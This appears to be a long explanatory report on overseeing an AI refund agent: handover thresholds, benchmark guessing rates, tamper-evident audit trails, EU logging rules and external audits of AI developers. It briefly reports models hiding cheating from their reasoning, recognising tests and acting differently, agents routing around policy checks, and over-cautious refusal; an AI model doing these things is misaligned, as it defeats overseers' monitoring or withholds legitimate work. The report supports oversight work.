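With the sorted score from the table, the shop hands over the 200 requests scored at 65% and lets the agent act on the 800 scored at 96.25%. The 200 contain 70 of the 100 errors, which leaves 30 errors in 800, or 3.75%. With the flat score, the shop would in effect choose the 200 at random. They would contain about 20 errors, leaving about 80 in 800, or 10%, the same rate it started with.

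The costs per 1,000 requests are:

| Policy | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts alone | 0 | 100 | €8,000 |
| Hand over 200 with the flat score | 200 | 80 | €7,200 |
| A person reviews everything | 1,000 | 0 | €4,000 |
| Hand over 200 with the sorted score | 200 | 30 | €3,200 |

Handing low-confidence cases to people looks like a safeguard, but if the confidence score doesn't help predict errors, the process costs much more than having people check everything. A supplier who offers "human review of low-confidence cases" should therefore be able to say what share of the system's errors those cases contain.

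With the sorted score, 8,000 of the 40,000 monthly requests go to people. At five minutes each, that is about 667 hours of work, or roughly four full-time employees, even if the cases arrive evenly. The agent still makes about 1,200 errors a month on the requests it handles alone. If the shop has enough staff for only half the reviews, it should review the 4,000 requests with the lowest confidence. This requires the score to rank requests within the group by their risk of error (discrimination), but it doesn't require calibration.

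The shop also needs enough test cases. With 30 errors in 800 cases, the 95% range for the true error rate runs from about 2.5% to a little over 5%, so the test only just supports letting the agent act alone at a threshold of 0.95. The shop should set the threshold on one batch of cases and check it on another, because a threshold chosen to suit one batch will usually do worse on the next.

### How often current models guess

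The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related measure for the latest models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm then calculates

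guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right.

In late 2026 the rates of leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. The figures for Google's two models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about" are derived from the firm's other figures.

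| Model | Correct answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | about 65% to 79% | 59% | about 12% to 21% |

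The rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers many questions correctly can still have a high rate. Fable is more likely than Opus to guess when it doesn't have the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it has the answer more often.

A low guessing rate can also come from excessive caution. A model that refused every question would score zero. The rate doesn't show how many correct answers a cautious model held back. It doesn't measure calibration either, since a wrong answer counts the same whether the model was 60% or 99% sure of it.

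The rate also depends on the questions and the settings. Argon's rate was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a month before the firm removed the questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 51% to 50%. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. The same name can also refer to different measures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and later 2%, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported, but these figures are so far from 51% that they must measure something else.

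Newer versions don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The rate then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The shop should therefore recheck its threshold whenever the supplier changes the model, since an update could change the number of handovers and the errors that remain.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable scores 67 and Argon 46. Since a wrong answer cancels one right answer, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. For the shop, a correct refund by the agent saves €4 compared with a review, and a wrong one loses €76. One error therefore cancels 19 correct refunds, which puts the shop's threshold at 95%. If refund requests were like these questions,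 Argon would save the shop about €40 per 100 requests compared with reviewing everything, and Fable would lose it about €600. A stricter instruction might make Fable decline to answer more often and put it ahead of Argon, but the shop could find this out only by testing. The refund agent can also look up orders, so its results may be very different from those of a model answering from memory.

### Should predictability come before performance?

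Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that developers and users should put predictability ahead of performance. They imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of journeys properly. One fails only on winding roads, another fails only in fog, and others fail in no simple pattern. As with the airline's two assistants, the average is the same, but a passenger can avoid only the failures that follow a pattern.

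People need to predict whether a self-driving car's journey will end safely, which is easier than predicting each turn of the steering wheel. One measure of a system's unpredictability is the lowest average error, such as the Brier score, that any available predictor can achieve within a given budget. The same system may therefore be predictable to an engineer who has an assessor but not to a passenger.

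Their main reason is that other safeguards depend on this kind of foresight. A driver can take over in difficult conditions only if someone identifies them in time. Courts often tie liability to whether a harm was foreseeable. An operator can keep a system within safe conditions only by knowing which conditions are safe.

Predictability alone is not enough because, as Zhou, Casares and colleagues concede, a model that always fails is fully predictable. So is a refund agent that hands over every request, which is why the shop's claim needs a limit on handovers. AA-Omniscience had a similar problem at its launch in 2025, when a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked ahead of 33 of the 36 real models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

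Zhou, Casares and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off and suggest reporting both sides, for example by showing how many cases a system must turn away to reach each error rate. That is sound advice, but it weakens the claim that predictability should come first. The more predictable of two systems is plainly better if they perform equally well, but otherwise the choice depends on how much harm each system's shortcomings would do.

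The shop can work out how much predictability is worth to it. Its agent is right 90% of the time and, with the sorted score, costs €3,200 per 1,000 requests. A rival agent that is right 95% of the time but has a flat score costs €4,000, whether it acts alone or people review everything, so the less accurate agent is cheaper. A flat-score rival that is right 97% of the time costs only €2,400 acting alone, even though nobody can tell which 30 requests it will get wrong. Such a rival would cost the same as the shop's agent at 96% accuracy, so the sorted score is worth six percentage points of accuracy here. If an error cost €800 instead of €80, the threshold for acting alone would rise to 0.995. None of these agents could then act alone on any request, and the shop would need a score that picks out requests with fewer than one error in 200.

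## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

The shop can set thresholds and count failures only if someone can find out afterwards what the agent did. Suppose a customer complains in September that a €180 refund from March went to the wrong account. Running the request again won't show what the agent did in March, because identical runs can differ and the model, prompt and order database may have changed since then. The shop has to rely on whatever records it saved at the time.

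### Debugging logs and audit trails

Most software keeps a debugging log, which engineers use to find faults. They choose what goes into it, may keep only a sample of entries when traffic is heavy, and delete old entries after a few weeks. This is fine while the engineers are the only readers. Tallam (2026) distinguishes audit from this kind of logging in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*: "Audit is not logging tagged for compliance". An audit trail also has to serve people who weren't there and may not trust those who were, such as a regulator or a customer's lawyer.

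A debugging log might record the March refund as "refund tool called, status OK". That proves a payment happened but omits the amount, the account, the rule that allowed the payment and the name of anyone who approved it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) want a record to show what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

### What one record has to hold

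*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action an agent takes. The table below applies this proposal to the March refund and adds the customer's message and the later reversal.

| What to record | The March refund |
|---|---|
| The request and the authority behind it | Message from a logged-in customer; the agent's account may pay up to €200 |
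| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | The exact version number of each |
| Information retrieved | The order record as it stood at 14:02, including the payment account |
| Action proposed by the model | Refund €180 to the account ending 4471 |
| Permission checks | "Amount under €200": passed |
| Human interventions | None |
| Action carried out | The payment tool received €180.00 for the account ending 4471 |
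| Outcome and any reversal | Paid at 14:03; shop recovered the money on 9 September |

With this record, a reviewer can see that the agent paid the account listed in the order database. If the customer had closed that account in February, the fault was in the outdated database, and replacing the model wouldn't fix it.

The record needs separate entries for the proposed action and the executed action because the software between them can change the action, for example when a tool update switches amounts from euros to cents. It also needs a copy of the retrieved information, since a shop, for example, will overwrite an order record when the customer updates the order. When a person approves an action, Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved it, when, and what the approver saw on the screen.

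The record also has to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

Sources disagree about whether to record the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies from model to model, may contain private information, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging. The reasoning is also weak evidence of what drove an action. During a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself, the share of a model's cheating that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng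 (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The shop can keep the reasoning as a lead for investigators, but it should use the tool calls to establish what happened.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An audit trail is of little use if the shop could quietly rewrite it after a complaint. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that serves as the text's fingerprint. Each entry in the chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if an entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one.

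Here is a toy version with three refunds. Each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in euros and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €45 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 45 = 45 | 45 |
| 2 | €20 | 45 | 7 × 45 + 20 = 335 | 35 |
| 3 | €80 | 35 | 7 × 35 + 80 = 325 | 25 |

Now suppose an employee changes the second refund to €90 to cover up a theft:

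1. The second entry's fingerprint becomes 05, because 7 × 45 + 90 = 405.
2. The third entry still contains the old fingerprint, 35, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch.
3. The employee therefore rewrites the third entry as well, putting 05 in place of 35. Its own fingerprint becomes 15, because 7 × 5 + 80 = 115.
4. The chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 15 instead of 25. Anyone who kept a copy of the 25 can tell that someone has altered the records.

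Two digits are far too few for real use. The employee could have changed €20 to €120 without affecting the fingerprint, since 7 × 45 + 120 = 435. Real systems make such matches impractical to find by using functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long.

Even with a good hash function, the protection depends on keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where the shop can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its fingerprint. It also never detected a fork, in which the operator shows different people different versions of the history, each internally consistent. Their full system, which groups entries into batches and regularly publishes a fingerprint on a public blockchain, detected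 every attack. They estimate that publishing the fingerprints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

Few organisations need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it justified when two parties in a dispute have not agreed in advance on an intermediary they both trust. For internal audits, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. The shop could also send the day's last fingerprint to its accountants each evening. The full system adds little delay, taking about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log.

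### What a hash chain does not guarantee

An action that was never recorded leaves no broken link in the chain. If the agent pays a fourth refund through an old payment route that doesn't write to the log, the three entries above still check out. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all. Entries may also be false, because someone who takes over the server can add invented events to the chain with valid fingerprints.

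The best remedy is to compare the trail with a record that someone else keeps. If the bank lists 9,412 refunds for the month and the trail contains 9,409, three payments bypassed the recorder. This works for payments because the bank records them too. If the agent opens an unrelated customer's file, there may be no second record unless the database separately logs who reads what.

### Five properties of an auditable agent

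Tamper evidence is only one of five properties that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for an audit whose verdict would stand up to challenge. They published the framework in April 2026 and give two measures for each property:

| Property | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details kept for each |
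| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, including retries and approvals; amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traced all the way back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
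| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Level of protection (none, append-only, hash-chained or digitally signed); time needed to verify it |

For policy checkability, the least familiar of these, Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on each rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the shop requires staff approval for refunds above €200, but its log has no field for approvals. Reviewers then can't tell whether any of these refunds followed the rule, and logging millions more events in the same format won't help. The shop can find such gaps before release by listing the fields needed to check each rule.

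This only works for rules that a program can check. "No refund above €200 without approval" qualifies, but "don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement. The score also weights all rules equally, so a shop that has 20 rules and can't check the one about paying the right person still scores 95%.

At the highest level of integrity, a digital signature lets an outsider verify who signed a record, but the shop could still rewrite its own log and sign it again. The outside copy of the fingerprint is therefore still necessary.

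Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements. The most useful comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules before it runs, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The check added 8.3 milliseconds to the median call and no more than about 23 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but by the 3/p rule this excludes only miss rates above about 6%.

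False alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the refund agent makes eight calls per request and the errors are independent, about 9% of requests, or roughly 3,700 a month, would trigger at least one false alarm. The shop could probably lower the rate by adjusting the rules to its own tools, but it should measure the rate before release.

The other two sets of measurements are weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. Nian and colleagues treat these as a sign that the projects also lack the basis for trustworthy records, but security flaws are an indirect measure of auditability. A later version of the same scanner also classified 615 of its 680 findings on the AI assistant OpenClaw as likely false positives.

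They also tested a way to identify which agent wrote which part of a text when the logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, and it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. This could help when an agent's output ends up in a report or email without its log. But it can't show which rules applied, and it doesn't repair a record that someone has altered.

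Nian and colleagues built all the tools in these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system. They also don't say what score is good enough for any of the properties.

### Who has to build the records

In May 2026, an international meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore led to a set of ten principles for managing agents, including auditability. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The duties fall on different organisations:

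- The agent's developer builds the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The developer should also give users a way to see what the agent did for them.
- The deployer, here the shop, adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts based on them.
- When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent across organisations.

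The split leaves the shop dependent on its supplier. If the developer's software doesn't capture which customer records the agent opened, the shop can't add that information by changing a setting. Before it buys, the shop should ask for a complete sample record and check the sample against its own rules. Under the principle, records should also include the reasoning that Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out, so the shop has to settle with the supplier whether it will be recorded.

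### Testing whether the records work

Even if a supplier's record format is well designed, the shop needs to know whether people can use the records. In the closest published experiment, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched records of simulated failures. To find the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command, they searched an ordinary text log and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. With structured fields, they found the right entry straight away. But they planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, so the test doesn't show how well an outsider could investigate a real incident. Tallam reports successful reconstruction in every trial, but those trials used a reference implementation of the proposed design and no live agent.

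The shop can run a more demanding test on its own records:

1. **Draw the cases.** It picks 80 past requests at random from the bank's list of payments and the customer inbox. It shouldn't draw them from the audit trail, because a case that never reached the trail could then never come up. It can add a separate group of rare cases, such as reversed refunds.
2. **Choose the reviewer.** Someone outside the team that built or runs the agent gets the records and nothing else. Asking the engineers for help isn't allowed, since they may have left by the time a real dispute arises.
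3. **Ask the same questions about every case.** Each row of the refund table above becomes a question, which makes eight per case and 640 in all. The reviewer may answer "the records don't show this".
4. **Check the answers.** The shop compares them with independent evidence, such as bank statements, the customer's copy of the messages and what staff remember. For some questions no such evidence exists. The shop should therefore add a few staged requests for which it knows every step.
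5. **Score completeness, correctness and time.** Completeness is the share of questions that the reviewer could answer. Correctness is the share of those answers that were right, among the ones the shop could check.

Suppose the reviewer answers 560 of the 640 questions, so completeness is 87.5%. The 80 missing answers could all be about human approvals, one in each case, which the shop could fix by adding a field. Or they could be all eight answers for ten of the cases, which would mean that one request in eight was never recorded in the trail. The score is the same either way, so the shop has to look at where the gaps are.

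If the shop can check all 560 answers and 532 are right, correctness is 95%. The 28 wrong answers deserve more attention than the 80 missing ones, because a reviewer who sees a gap knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer could lead the shop to blame the wrong person or reject a valid complaint.

The time each reconstruction takes matters because incidents rarely involve a single case. At an average of 15 minutes each, the 80 cases take 20 hours. If a faulty update affected 2,000 refunds, reconstructing them by hand would take 500 hours, so the shop would need software that can search the records.

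The sample size limits the conclusion here too. Even if the reviewer reconstructs all 80 cases perfectly, the 3/p rule excludes only a failure rate above about 4%, or 1,600 requests a month. The shop should repeat the test after major changes, since an update to a tool can remove a field without warning.

### What EU law requires

The logging duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. A bank's model for scoring loan applicants is high-risk under the Act, but the shop's refund agent probably isn't.

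Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

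Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would barely have covered the complaint about the March refund. An organisation whose customers can dispute a decision for two years should choose a retention period that covers those two years.

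Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. The European standard refers to the international one and connects it to the Act. Organisations that follow the European standard will be presumed to comply once the EU has formally adopted it.

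According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what the instructions for use must include about logging. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, gives a planned publication date of June 2027. If the edition is published then, organisations will have less than six months to apply it before the first duties take effect.

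### When the records have to be deleted

A complete audit trail is also a large collection of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations, with exceptions, for example, when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when it needs them for a legal claim. A fraudster therefore can't simply demand that the shop delete the evidence. But most customers who ask for erasure aren't in a dispute, and deleting their entries from a hash chain would break it.

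The common solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. In the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain contains only fingerprints and basic facts such as the time and the tool's name. The full records are encrypted and stored elsewhere. Once the operator destroys the key, nobody can read the record, but the chain stays intact.

In that design, a formula derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, which is derived from a single master secret. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the master secret can calculate it again. A shop that expects requests for erasure would do better to create a separate random key for each case. Fingerprints can also give information away, because there are few enough possible order numbers that someone could compute the fingerprint of every one and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the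 record before hashing prevents this, provided the shop destroys the string along with the key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the organisation keeps the data and whether the remaining facts still identify a person. Nian and colleagues suggest further measures, such as recording only what the rules require and blacking out sensitive fields, but they haven't established which of these leave enough detail for an audit.

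Erasure always reduces the ability to reconstruct a decision. Once the key is gone, a reviewer can prove that the shop recorded something at 14:03 on a day in March, but not what it was. The shop should keep a list of the cases it has erased and the reason for each, so that the next reviewer can tell a lawful deletion from a missing record.

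## Who audits the system, with what access

The shop chose the reviewer, the cases and the questions when it tested its own records. An audit is a more formal check, in which someone who didn't build the system compares it with a stated standard and reports to people who will rely on the result. The shop might want one to convince its board or its insurer that the refund agent is fit to handle all 40,000 requests a month.

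How much those readers can conclude depends on terms that the shop and the auditor must settle before the work starts: what the auditor will measure the system against, what the auditor may see, who pays and who may publish the results.

### What the auditor measures against

The shop could have an auditor check its claim that the agent has no more than one severe failure per 10,000 requests. It could also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run something. The certifier checks that the shop has put someone in charge of the agent, that the shop assesses the agent's risks, reviews the results and corrects problems, and that staff follow these procedures in practice.

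Such a certificate covers how the shop works, not how often the agent fails. If the shop's procedure is to test every update on 300 requests, and it always does so and files the results, it could earn the certificate. The standard sets no number of test cases, even though 300 are far too few to support the shop's claim. A product test of 30,000 requests without a failure supports the shop's limit for the version tested, but it doesn't show that the shop will test again when the supplier changes the model.

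For the most advanced models, there may be no agreed standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can still give an opinion, but another equally competent auditor might give a different one.

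### How much the auditor may see

| Access | What the auditor could do at the shop | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send 3,000 test requests and, if all are clean, rule out a severe failure rate above 1 in 1,000 | Whether real customers' requests resemble the test |
| Records | Check 30,000 past refunds against the bank's list, enough to support the limit of 1 in 10,000 | Anything the shop didn't record |
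| Model internals | Look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests and behaves differently in them | What those signs mean, since the methods are immature |
| Staff | Learn that developers tuned the agent on the test cases, or that reviewers approve refunds without reading them | Whether the staff are right, until the auditor finds other evidence |

The shop can open its records and make its staff available, but only the model's developer can give access to the internals.

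Until recently, outside evaluators of advanced models often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this access is inadequate. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. A model may also detect that it is being evaluated. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to do the deeper evaluations itself. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because evaluators can't find out whether a developer left a monitor switched off just by questioning the model.

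METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with the developer Anthropic at several levels of access. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 mainly through the API that customers use (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but didn't have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had the same kind of access for ten business days, and Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). This gave METR far more evidence than it could have produced in ten days, but it made the assessment depend on what Anthropic chose to measure and report.

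### Who employs the auditor, who pays and who may publish

An internal auditor knows the company's systems, can talk to anyone on staff and can come back every month. But the managers who want to release the AI agent may also decide whether the auditor is promoted. An outside auditor is more convincing to customers and regulators, but usually has less time and depends on the company for information.

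An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the audited company pays it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. The shop can reduce the problem by fixing the fee in advance and paying it regardless of what the auditor finds.

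Who controls publication of an audit can matter as much as who pays for it. Suppose half of all refund agents are good, and an audit passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If each supplier commissions one audit and must publish the result, an agent that passes has a 75% chance of being good (0.45 ÷ 0.60). If each supplier can instead commission three independent audits and publish only a favourable one, almost every good agent will get at least one pass, but so will 66% of the bad ones. The chance that an agent with a published pass is good then falls to about 60%, even though the auditors are just as careful. A buyer should ask whether the supplier could have suppressed the report and whether it commissioned any others.

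### Banks and their models

Banks have the longest experience of auditing models, because they have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two US bank regulators, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It called for validation with some independence from the people who developed and used a model. The regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed.

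Validators assess whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. For example, if a bank's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. If 80 do, chance alone is very unlikely to explain it, because the standard deviation is only about 7 when borrowers default independently. The validators would then ask whether the model is wrong or a recession hit many borrowers at once.

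The bank's internal auditors generally check whether the validators did this work rigorously, rather than repeating it. SR 26-2 treats the rigour of the review as more important than how the bank is organised, so having a separate validation department doesn't guarantee quality. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validators have finished.

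The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. In that case, the bank has to rely more on comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened. The shop is in the same position with its refund agent.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For these systems, the bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

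A bank might use an agent to collect documents from loan applicants, enter their income into a scoring model and pass on the decision. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent mistakes a yearly income for a monthly one, the model will correctly calculate a score from the wrong number, and a validator who examines only the model won't find the error. Because the guidance excludes the agent, the bank is left to write its own standard for the whole system. It could keep the idea of effective challenge and add tests that a scoring model never needed, such as whether the agent can act without authority.

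The regulators may eventually say more. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says they plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request would only collect comments, so banks would then have to wait for any new guidance based on it.

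### New York's mandatory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. Employers who violate the law can face civil penalties.

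The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the result it publishes is bad. The audit also doesn't have to establish whether the software picks good employees, and software that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

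In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the employers for whom the students found no documents are breaking the law, because some don't use such software and each employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered.

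The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and made 13 recommendations. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law because candidates often don't know that software screened them.

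An audit requirement therefore needs a way to identify who is subject to it. New York could have required every large employer to file a short statement each year, including those that don't use the software the audit rule covers. Failing to file would then be a violation that an inspector could detect without knowing what software the employer uses.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

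Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and has had METR review parts of them. Part of the August 2026 report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A blog commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR's best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

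The reason for the low risk rating matters more than METR's agreement with it. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the rating may stop being true when Anthropic trains a more capable model. Well-tested safeguards would give more reason to expect the rating to last.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

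METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, that rated the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development as very low. METR agreed with the rating, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

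METR could reach a more specific conclusion in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because it had access to a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews of the August report covered different risks, so the extra access can't explain the whole difference between them.

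Auditors with deeper access see evidence that they may not be able to publish. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside the November review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the rest. Cotra's objection applies here too, since other researchers can't develop better standards from evidence they never see.

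### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, and on 16 November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

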